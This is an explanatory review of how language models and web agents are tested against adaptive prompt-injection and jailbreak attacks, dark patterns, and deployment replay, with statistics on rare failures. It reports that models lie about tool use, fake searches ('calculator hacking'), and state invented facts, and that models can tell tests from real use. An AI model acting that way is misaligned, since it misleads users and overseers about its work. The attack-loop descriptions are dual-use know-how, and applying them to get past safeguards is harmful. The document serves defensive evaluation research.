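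*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of access an attacker can have to the target model. At the highest, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output. At the middle level, the attacker sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible words, and at the lowest, only the finished response. Probabilities help the attacker because they can show which of two refused attempts came closer to compliance, even when the refusals look the same.

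Most tuned attacks follow the same loop, whatever access the attacker has to the target. The attacker proposes candidates, scores them on the target, keeps the most promising and uses them to propose the next batch. People do this by trial and error. A program can do it by calculating from the target's parameters, training an attacker model with rewards, or having a language model vary the best attempts so far.

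### Fixed goals, new attacks

Replaying old attacks leaves out this loop. But researchers who ran searches had trouble comparing results, because each team chose its own goals, judge and settings. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks, and found that one neglected setting, the length at which testers cut off the target's response, could change the attack success rate by up to 30%.

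HarmBench, a benchmark by Mazeika and colleagues, standardises the goals, the judge and the settings. It lists 510 harmful behaviours, 100 for development and 410 for testing, and attackers and defenders may not tune on the test behaviours. Each attack method generates its own test cases rather than using a fixed set, and some methods do so by querying the target and revising. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 methods against 33 models and defences, and found no attack or defence that worked in every case.

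A HarmBench score can therefore come from a tuned attack or from a replay. A team that tests a new model on the prompts from another team's HarmBench run is replaying old attacks, even though it uses the standard goals and judge.

### Twelve defences retested

Nasr and colleagues retested twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. They argue that developers commonly test such defences with stored attacks, or with general-purpose search programs on small budgets. For each defence, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it to that defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

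Two of the defences change the prompt to make the user's request stand out from untrusted text. AgentDojo's stored attacks had a success rate as low as 1% against them, but a tuned search had a success rate above 95% against both. Nasr and colleagues also held a public contest with more than 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks against one of these defences and 178 against the other. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a flaw in the scoring.

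The twelve rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues largely kept each defence's original benchmark and did not use the same attack on all of them. They warn against comparing the numbers. The retest does show that a near-zero rate on stored attacks was a poor guide to how these defences would fare against a determined expert. How much of the difference came from feedback is unclear, since the new attacks also had larger budgets and more skilled designers.

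### What feedback contributes

Jain and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of feedback. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and targets, and ran five battles for every scenario and pair of models, or 945 in all. They calculated what the attack success rate would have been if they had stopped the same battles earlier.

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 as target | GPT-5.4 as target | Gemini 2.5 Pro as target |
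|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |
| 95% interval at 15 rounds | 5.4–11.5% | 6.8–13.3% | 13.1–21.4% |

These figures come from the revised paper. In their earlier abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds.

The intervals treat the 21 scenarios as fixed, so they leave out uncertainty about how the models would do in other scenarios. Intervals for a single scenario are much wider. Opus 4.6 failed in 9 of the 15 battles in which it had to keep a previous user's password secret (60%, with an interval of 36% to 80%). The rates were also still rising when the battles ended at round 15, a limit Jain and colleagues had set to save computation. The number of successes against GPT-5.4 rose from 21 to 30 between the tenth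 round and the fifteenth.

Extra rounds might help simply by giving the attacker more chances. To check this, Jain and colleagues ran battles in three scenarios, with 15 attempts per battle. An attacker that could not see its earlier attempts or the replies to them won none of 36 battles, while an attacker with the full record won 13 of 36. Feedback therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain in this experiment. But the experiment was small, and Opus 4.6 was the attacker in 11 of the 13 wins. Two of the wins are also doubtful, because the attacker had repaired the faulty code that the target was supposed to reject.

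The target's memory also affects how often attacks succeed. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 won 57.4% of its battles against targets that started afresh each round, but only 31.5% against targets that remembered the conversation. When its instructions also described the conversation as ongoing, it won 14.8%. Testing with fresh sessions suits a service where an attacker can start again after every refusal, but it may overstate the danger where that isn't possible.

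Jain and colleagues also measured how specific successful attacks were to the model they targeted. They stored the messages from 62 successful battles and replayed each sequence three times on each of the three models. The replays succeeded 67.2% of the time on the original target (interval 58.1% to 75.8%) and 11.8% of the time on the other two models (7.3% to 17.2%). All 62 sequences had already worked once, so neither rate is an estimate of how often a new search would succeed. But a tester who had only the replays on other models would have seen less than a fifth of the success rate on the original targets.

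### Two comparisons of defences

A direct way to measure what tuning adds is to test the same defence with both stored and tuned attacks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, did this for an undefended model and seven published defences, using the most successful attack of each kind against each one. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with stored attacks to 41.8% with tuned ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

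However, the two averages come from different cases. He and colleagues ran the stored attacks on 420 cases. Running every tuned attack on all of them would have taken too many resources, so they used 40 cases per model, chosen from those where that model was vulnerable. Some of the gap may therefore come from easier cases. As an extreme example, if a stored attack worked on 84 of 420 cases (20%) and the tester kept 40 of those 84, the same attack would score 100% on the smaller set without any tuning. Running the stored attacks on each model's 40 cases would separate the effect of tuning from the effect of case selection.

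A second comparison shows that the word "adaptive" covers attacks of very different strength. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested defences built on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. One was Meta-SecAlign, which was also among the twelve that Nasr and colleagues broke. Stored attacks succeeded against it 28.9% of the time, and a simple tuned attack succeeded 5.5% of the time. Another attack, PISmith, uses reinforcement learning to train a new attacker model for each target. With ten attempts per example on 1,024 examples, it succeeded on 94.0%, close to the 97.9% it achieved against the same model with no defence. If Peng and colleagues had stopped at the simple tuned attack, they could have reported that Meta-SecAlign resisted adaptive attacks.

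PISmith had a 9.0% success rate against SecOPD, Peng and colleagues' own defence. SecOPD trains the model to answer a prompt containing an injection as the original model would have answered it without the injection, and gives feedback on each word of the answer. The attack's success rate was 61.2% against a rival method that gave one score to the whole answer. To avoid counting false successes, Peng and colleagues had two judge models assess each likely success three times and counted it only if all six verdicts agreed.

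Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD look almost equally good on AgentDojo's stored attacks, which succeed against them 5.5% and 4.7% of the time, respectively. Only the trained attacker revealed a large difference between them.

### What a failed search leaves open

The 94.0% and the 9.0% support conclusions of different strength. A successful attack proves that the target has a weakness, provided the judge was right, but a failed search shows only that one attacker did not find one within its budget.

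Let $S_A(b)$ be the share of goals that attacker $A$ achieves with budget $b$, and let $F$ be the share that the best attacker allowed by the threat model could achieve. If a longer search continues a shorter one, then for a larger budget $b'$,

$$S_A(b) \le S_A(b') \le F.$$

Ignoring sampling error, the test shows that $F$ is between 94% and 100% for Meta-SecAlign and between 9% and 100% for SecOPD. SecOPD is very probably more secure, but the inequality alone does not prove it.

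A failed search is stronger evidence of robustness if the same attacker has beaten comparable targets, as PISmith clearly has, but weaker if the attacker may have stalled. An attacker that learns from rewards has little to learn from when the target almost never fails, so a low success rate could mean that the search never got started. Using a different kind of attacker, or several times the budget, would help to distinguish a stalled search from a robust target. He et al. partly did this by trying six tuned attacks on their own defence, RETA, none of which succeeded more than 10% of the time.

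An attacker's failure can be misleading, as one scenario run by Jain and colleagues clearly shows. The target runs a shop in a game, and the attacker tries to get goods for free. Opus 4.6 lost all five of its battles against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5.4 won all five against the same target, and Gemini won four against a copy of itself. In a later experiment, Opus 4.6 won 10 of 15. A tester who had run only the first five Opus 4.6 battles would have found no sign of the weakness.

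This is the best argument for using several attackers. Jain and colleagues measured the benefit by counting the distinct messages that succeeded. Against each target, the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many as the best single attacker. That figure probably overstates the value of variety, because the three attackers also had three times as many battles. Their successes never overlapped. Against Opus 4.6, for example, they found 15, 7 and 3 messages, 25 in total. But messages count as distinct if they differ by a word, so the best attacker might have found about 45 against Opus 4.6 if it had fought all the battles itself. The game shop is better evidence, because a second attacker there found a weakness that the first had missed.

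### When the attacker is weaker than the target

The choice of attacker can change the result as much as the choice of target. Against the same three targets, Opus 4.6 won 16.8% of its battles as the attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro 12.1% and GPT-5.4 5.4%. Part of the difference may come from attackers refusing to write attacks, a limitation Jain and colleagues list for their method.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed that complication by retraining 22 open models so that they no longer refused. They then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 HarmBench behaviours. They used four attack methods, allowed up to 25 attempts per behaviour, and recorded the best method's success rate for each pair. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark covering many subjects.

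More capable attackers succeeded more often, and the relation was close to a straight line. More capable targets were harder to break, and the success rate fell sharply once the target's score passed that of the strongest attacker, about 0.62. Panfilov and colleagues describe this with a curve for each target:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) \approx \alpha_t + \beta_t\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \operatorname{logit}(m_a) - \operatorname{logit}(m_t).$$

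Here $m_a$ and $m_t$ are the MMLU-Pro scores of the attacker and the target, $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the constants $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are fitted to the data. For example, if $\alpha_t=0$ and $\beta_t=1$ for every target in a family, then under this curve an attacker that scores 0.62 would succeed 50% of the time against a target with the same score, 29% against one that scores 0.80, and 15% against one that scores 0.90.

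A developer who tests each new model with the same attacker could report steady progress only because the attacker was falling behind. Anyone still using the old attacker would succeed less often, but real attackers can switch to newer models too. OpenAI therefore had reason to keep training GPT-Red against its latest models.

Capability only partly explains how hard a model is to break. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their capability scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training. More capable models also tend to be newer, and their developers may have trained them more carefully for safety, so the trend does not show that capability itself protects them. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues had found no relation between a model's size and its robustness.

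Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. They represent a human attacker by a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898, which is a weak basis for the forecast because an exam score doesn't measure persistence, teamwork or knowledge of what other people have tried. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, human participants succeeded in every scenario they attacked. Panfilov and colleagues' own results also give reason to doubt the forecast, because attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in subjects such as psychology than with their scores in science and mathematics.

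### Limits on the attacker

A common objection to tuned attacks is that they assume an unrealistic attacker, since few people who write a hostile e-mail have expert knowledge of the defence, thousands of free attempts and a cluster of processors. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left computation unrestricted because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how hard it was to break. They follow a convention from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources. A cipher can meet that standard because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on ordinary hardware offers no comparable security.

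Tuned attacks are a good way to test a developer's claim that a defence is secure, but they do not show how much damage ordinary attackers will do next month. To estimate that, the tester has to give the attacker realistic limits, and can still search for attacks within them.

Some limits concern the attacker's access. He and colleagues let the attacker write anything into the data an assistant retrieves, but not change the user's request, the developer's instructions or the model. The attacker knows how the defence works and can watch what the assistant does, which participants in the e-mail contest could not.

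Another limit concerns what the attacker's text looks like. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, trained an attacker to cause failures with text that was likely to occur anyway. They borrowed the idea from adaptive stress testing, which engineers use to look for likely failures in systems such as self-driving cars. In their set-up, a conversation $s$ is under way, the attacker adds some text $x$, and a frozen target continues with $z$. The attacker's reward is

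$$R = \alpha\,u(z) + \zeta\,u(x,z) + \gamma\,\frac{\log p(x\mid s)}{\text{length of }x},$$

where $u$ is a classifier's score for unsafe content and $p(x\mid s)$ is the probability that the target itself would have written $x$ at that point. The last term is a penalty for unlikely text. With $\gamma=0$ the attacker is free to use any text that works, and a larger $\gamma$ holds it closer to ordinary conversation.

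Hardy and colleagues found a mild trade-off between the two aims. With the penalty, their attacker produced unsafe continuations about five times as often as earlier methods, using text that was about twice as likely. Across four models, between 22% and 75.8% of continuations were unsafe. However, the targets had only learned to continue text, in this case Reddit conversations, and had no training as assistants. The target's own probabilities are also a rough stand-in for what people write, since an e-mail that reads naturally may still be one that only an attacker would send.

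A third limit is the time and computing that attacks require, which testers seldom report. According to their logs, Jain and colleagues' 945 battles took about 104 hours of running time and, by a rough estimate, 110 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process). Counting the failed battles, each of the 108 successes took about an hour and a million tokens. This would deter a bulk spammer, but almost nobody who wanted a particular company's data.

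### Tuned attacks in system cards

Some developers now publish results for tuned attacks in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe its testing. In Anthropic's cards, the results depend strongly on the setting and the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a success rate of 0% in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

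The card for Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on adaptive attackers that reports Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests separately. In coding, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them, as VentureBeat reported. In web browsing, professional red-teamers worked in 129 environments that Anthropic had held out from training, and succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The rates without safeguards are more informative about the model itself than the rates with safeguards, which better describe the product that people use.

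The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate in the browser fell to zero across 129 scenarios for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. If the scenarios were a random sample of browsing tasks, and each had the same attackers and budget, zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. The rate could be higher by any amount against stronger attackers.

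The same card also reports Opus 5's results on a Gray Swan benchmark. According to figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), Opus 5 failed 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, failed 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, which makes it easier to compare companies' models. But like GPT-5's rate on the replayed contest e-mails, the 2.0% does not show how Opus 5 would fare against attacks tuned to it.

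## Testing a model with fixed, faithful inputs

Gray Swan's fixed set consists of attacks, but a fixed set doesn't have to. The developer of an e-mail assistant may want to know how often it will mishandle a mailbox next month. The developer then needs faithful inputs, in roughly the proportions users will bring them, because a search for the assistant's worst failure can't measure how often it fails.

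### Building the set

The tester first defines who the users are, what they ask for, and which tools and mailboxes the assistant can reach. If the assistant is already in service, the tester can draw a random sample of real requests. For a new product, the tester has to construct likely requests from other evidence, such as the records of a similar product. The result applies only to the situations the tester defined. For example, a test on a sample of office mailboxes doesn't measure the failure rate for people who use the assistant to run a shop.

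To measure the effect of one feature, such as a hostile message, the tester pairs each case with a control that has the same mailbox and request but no hostile message. Suppose the assistant sends an unrequested e-mail in 12% of cases with the message and in 4% of the controls. The message then accounts for 8 of the 12 percentage points. The controls also show whether the assistant can do the task at all.

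Recording completed tasks as well as failures is useful because a defence can prevent failures by stopping the work. In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested web agents, which are models that operate a browser for a user. They added a second model to check each click before the agent made it. One such checker cut the share of 200 tasks in which an agent called UI-TARS clicked on something deceptive from 23.5% to 0%, but the share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 43.5% to 35.5%.

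The tester then freezes the set before seeing results, since a tester may be tempted to drop cases as unfair after a favoured model fails them. Every model gets the same inputs, tools, instructions, step limit and judge. The tester reports each rate with an interval, whose width depends mainly on the number of separate situations. Running 100 inputs ten times each produces 1,000 results. But if a model responds to a given input in much the same way every time, a 70% failure rate still has a 95% interval of about 61% to 79%, as it would after one run of each.

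### Why a realistic look is not enough

Test inputs can look authentic to a person and still misrepresent how a model is used. The set of inputs may contain too many rare situations, or its tools may return tidier results than real tools do. A model may also notice signs of a test that a person would overlook.

For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from real use or from a test. The model labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests. The figure was 100% for SWE-bench, a programming benchmark with tasks from real software projects. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a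 file called solution.py.

Besides using a classifier of this kind, evaluators can also check faithfulness by comparing the mix of situations in the test set with the mix in real use. The most direct check is to run a deployed model through the test and see whether it fails as often as it does with real users. If it doesn't, the test misrepresents real use, even if nobody can see how.

### Hostile pages that nobody tuned to the model

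Faithful inputs can be hostile without being tuned to any model. Many websites use *dark patterns*, page designs that steer people into things they did not intend, such as paying for premium delivery because the site ticked the box in advance. Designers aim these patterns at human customers, but web agents will also encounter them in ordinary use, so a faithful test of web agents should include them.

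Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, assembled 700 tasks of this kind, each with a goal that the agent could reach without falling for the pattern. For 100 of them, they saved copies of real web pages. For the other 600, language models generated websites and added dark patterns modelled on documented examples. An agent then tried each generated task, and its result guided revisions meant to make the pattern harder to avoid. Cuvin and colleagues ran this loop only once to avoid fitting the patterns to that agent, and human reviewers discarded almost 70% of what it produced. The generated tasks were therefore slightly tuned against an agent, while the real pages were not.

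Each generated task has a control version without the dark pattern. In the controls, each of the six agents completed at least 98.7% of tasks and never did what the pattern would have steered it towards, so the patterns clearly caused the failures. The real pages have no controls, because Cuvin and colleagues could not remove dark patterns from other people's sites.

They also recruited 200 people, who received the same instructions and no warning. People fell for 31.0% of the generated patterns and 33.4% of the real ones. The agents fell for 59.6% to 78.5% of the generated patterns and 55.0% to 71.4% of the real ones. The abstract's figure of over 70% for both sets is therefore too high for several agents, especially on real pages.

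The gap between agents and people varies widely with the type of pattern. In the table, the percentages come from the generated tasks, and o3 is an OpenAI model running in an agent called Browser-Use.

| Type of pattern | Generated tasks | Real pages | GPT-5 | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking (adding items or costs unannounced) | 90 | 45 | 62.5% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Urgency (countdowns, "last chance") | 80 | 4 | 76.8% | 50.0% | 22.7% |
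| Misdirection (confusing wording or buttons) | 160 | 19 | 50.9% | 56.3% | 23.3% |
| Social proof (claims that others are buying) | 110 | 6 | 88.6% | 60.0% | 17.7% |
| Obstruction (making the user's choice laborious) | 80 | 5 | 95.9% | 85.7% | 44.0% |
| Forced action (demanding an unneeded step) | 80 | 21 | 65.0% | 66.7% | 33.8% |
| All | 600 | 100 | 70.8% | 59.6% | 31.0% |

People are nearly as bad as GPT-5 at noticing an item that a site has slipped into the basket, and slightly worse than o3. This type of pattern makes up 45% of the real pages but only 15% of the generated tasks. If the generated tasks had the same mix as the real pages, GPT-5's overall rate would be about 65% and people's about 40%, compared with 69.9% and 33.4% on the real pages. The generated patterns may differ from real ones of the same type, but with only 100 real pages, differences of this size could be due to chance.

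The chance that an agent will go wrong on an ordinary shopping trip depends both on these percentages and on how many sites use dark patterns, and estimates of the number of such sites differ widely. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that 11% of shopping sites had them. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by consumer-protection agencies that found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps it examined. If an agent encountered one pattern on every such site, a 70% failure rate would mean a failure on about 8% of visits by the lower estimate and 53% by the higher.

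### Do more capable agents fall for more?

Ersoy and colleagues built TrickyArena, a set of four websites: a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal. They had tried copying live sites, but the copies often lost functions such as search and login. TrickyArena has 14 dark patterns that a tester can switch on or off separately, so every task has an exact control. It is less certain that the tasks are realistic, because the researchers had no studies of how people use web agents and chose tasks from their own habits and from online discussions among users. Each site also has a text box where the agent must write its answers, which a real shop would not have.

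Ersoy and colleagues ran six agents three times each on 88 combinations of a task and a single pattern. On average, the agents fell for the pattern 41% of the time. They also recorded whether the agent finished its task. The last column, calculated from the other columns, gives the share of finished tasks in which the agent had fallen for the pattern.

| Agent | Deceived, task done | Deceived, task failed | Avoided, task done | Avoided, task failed | Deceived, among tasks done |
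|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserUse | 46.2% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 17.0% | 77% |
| Skyvern | 40.5% | 31.8% | 15.9% | 11.7% | 72% |
| DoBrowser | 29.5% | 16.7% | 16.3% | 37.5% | 64% |
| VisualWebArena | 5.7% | 25.8% | 12.9% | 55.7% | 31% |
| Agent-E | 8.3% | 3.8% | 21.6% | 66.3% | 28% |
| WebArena | 5.0% | 9.9% | 17.9% | 67.2% | 22% |

WebArena fell for only 15% of patterns, but in two-thirds of its runs it neither fell for the pattern nor finished the task. Recordings of such runs showed agents getting stuck in loops at a pop-up or giving up before they reached the page with the pattern. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result for the undefended agent GLM-4.6V-Flash, which was deceived in 4% of tasks and failed about 86% for other reasons.

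However, incompetence doesn't explain the whole difference, because even among finished tasks, the three most capable agents were deceived far more often than the others. Ersoy and colleagues think BrowserUse and Skyvern are good at getting past obstacles and take the quickest way, such as accepting whatever a pop-up offers. The comparison isn't conclusive, since the few tasks a weak agent finishes may be ones in which the pattern is easy to avoid.

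All six agents in this experiment used the same language model, GPT-4o, so the spread from 12% to 72% comes from the software around the model. Cuvin and colleagues concluded that susceptibility depends mostly on the model, because four models in the same software had similar rates. Their other two agents differed in both model and software, so it is impossible to tell which mattered.

Cuvin and colleagues also compared four sizes of one model, Qwen-2.5-VL. The share of patterns the model fell for rose from 38.5% at 3 billion parameters to 73.7% at 72 billion, which they interpret as a sign that more capable models are more vulnerable. But the share of tasks the model completed also rose, from 11.7% to 38.6%. For the smallest model, the two shares add up to 50.2%, so at least 49.8% of its attempts ended in neither outcome. Much of the increase in patterns fallen for may come from larger models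 getting far enough in the task to meet the pattern.

The agents that completed nearly all the control tasks give a better comparison, because all of them could do the work. Among the models run in the same software, GPT-5 fell for 70.8% of the patterns and the older GPT-4o for 78.5%. Capability did not protect these agents, but these results show no sign that it made them more susceptible.

Some evidence suggests that longer reasoning can hurt. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell for 37.6% of patterns when it had 256 tokens for reasoning and 71.2% when it had 16,384, though it also completed more tasks with the larger budget. More reasoning made no clear difference to o3. In one example, a pop-up urged the user to buy a particular air fryer before it sold out. Gemini dismissed this as marketing and chose another product when it had few tokens for reasoning. When it had more, it closed the pop-up but later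 took the message as a hint that the air fryer was good, and bought it.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an older model in service can test with real conversations instead of building imitations. Williams and colleagues used this method, which they call deployment simulation, on OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Their study extended work that OpenAI described in a December 2025 post on production evaluations.

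A program samples user messages at random from recent conversations, after removing information that identifies the user. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message, discards the old model's reply and has the new model write a replacement. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had been tracking. Judge models with fixed instructions then measure how often each known kind occurs, and this rate is the forecast for the new model. After release, the same judges assess a sample of the new model's real conversations, so that OpenAI can compare the forecast with the observed rate.

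The method estimates $r_c(X)$, the rate of misbehaviour $c$ when a new model $X$ has its own users. The estimate is $r_c(X\to Y)$, the rate when $X$ answers users of $Y$, the model in service. It can be wrong if $X$ runs under different conditions in the replay than in real service, or if people use $X$ differently from the way they used $Y$.

The study drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, programming through Codex and conversations with attached files, so even this very faithful set represents only part of real use.

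### Forecasts and the rates after release

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, some involving forbidden content and others dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They made forecasts for GPT-5.4 and later worked out what the method would have forecast for earlier models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that would mean a forecast of 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

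The errors for single behaviours ranged widely. The table gives a selection for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
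| Stating facts it believes to be made up | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools rose threefold, almost exactly as forecast. The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

A forecast should at least beat simple alternatives. One alternative is Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations that earlier models handled badly, which OpenAI uses in its system cards. OpenAI warns that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic, but they might still show whether a new model is better or worse. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and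 Challenging Prompts in 7. When smaller changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

Replay did less well when compared with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Replay's predictions were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but they had no advantage on the planned measure, which averages over all 20. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer for 8. This subset favours replay because it consists of the behaviours for which assuming no change is wrong by at least that factor. A developer can't know before release which behaviours will change that much.

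OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but some were registered after the model's release. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before the release in March 2026, then improved the replay and registered new ones on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They later corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made replay look worse.

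To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users and the model were the same as in real service, so any difference in the rates had to come from the replay. These differences accounted for most of the large errors, and without them the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the replay generated answers through a different system from the one that serves users, and they have since fixed this.

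Replay can also reveal misbehaviour nobody had thought to look for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI noticed it while the model was in use. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a replay for that model and found the behaviour, which suggests they would have caught it before release. However, this is only one, fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it.

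Agents that use tools are harder to replay. A programming agent may issue hundreds of commands that change files or contact other systems, and letting an unreleased model run them could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the tools' responses. The imitator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A judge model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had refined the imitator against this judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might identify the real session more often.

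### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a model fails on none of $n$ independent inputs. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 3,000 inputs, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. A service that handles 10 million conversations a day could therefore have 10,000 failures a day even if the model got a perfect score on the test. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 30 million inputs without a failure.

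The same arithmetic applies to large tests. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations. For a test of that size, the bound is 0.003%, or 300 failures a day in the same service. OpenAI does not expect its replay to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

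The bound also assumes that the inputs are independent and that the judge never misses a failure. If 3,000 inputs consist of 300 requests in ten wordings each, and the wording makes no difference to the model, the bound is closer to 1 in 100. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. A few days later, OpenAI added a warning to the card that a test with no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

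A tester can sometimes do better by sampling unevenly, which Williams and colleagues suggest for future versions. Suppose 1% of conversations concern chemistry, and the tester fears a dangerous answer there. The tester could draw half of a 100,000-conversation sample from that 1%. If no failures appear, the bound for chemistry in the same service is about six failures a day, compared with about 300 from an even sample of the same size. The bound for everything else roughly doubles, from 300 to 600, so uneven sampling helps only if the tester has guessed correctly where the danger is.

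### Extrapolating the tail

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by measuring its probability of causing a failure, which they call its *elicitation probability*. A model's replies vary, so a query that gets a safe answer once might get a dangerous one if repeated a thousand or a million times. They found that the largest elicitation probability in a sample grows predictably with the number of queries. This let them use small samples to forecast the emergence of behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis across up to a thousand times as many queries.

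Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of queries whose elicitation probability is at most $\tau$. Among $n$ independent queries, the chance that at least one exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

If 1 query in 10,000 exceeds $\tau$, a sample of 10,000 queries has about a 63% chance of including at least one. But a tester with 1,000 queries will probably see none, and has to infer the tail of the distribution above $\tau$ from the values below it.

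Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, offers standard forms for this. One uses the score $s=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ approaches 1. Suppose that above some level the share of queries with a score greater than $s$ falls off as $e^{b-as}$, where the tester estimates $a$ and $b$ from the highest scores in the sample. The largest score among $n$ queries should be near the point where this share equals $1/n$, so

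$$s_n \approx \frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad -\ln p_n \approx C\,n^{-1/a},$$

where $p_n$ is the largest elicitation probability and $C=e^{-b/a}$.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 1,000 queries has a one in 100 million chance of causing a failure, and $1/a=0.25$. To forecast the risk for the riskiest of a million queries, the formula divides the logarithm of that probability by $1000^{0.25}\approx 5.6$, which gives a probability of about 4%. A test that recorded only failures would almost certainly have found none in the first thousand queries, so it would have provided no evidence of this risk. The forecast is very sensitive to the slope. It would be 1% with $1/a=0.2$ and 10% with $1/a=0.3$.

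The method assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond the sample. It would miss a separate group of queries, say one in a million, that nearly always cause a failure, if the test included no similar queries that cause failures less often. It also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Someone searching for a jailbreak doesn't draw queries at random, so the forecast is of little use for predicting tuned attacks.

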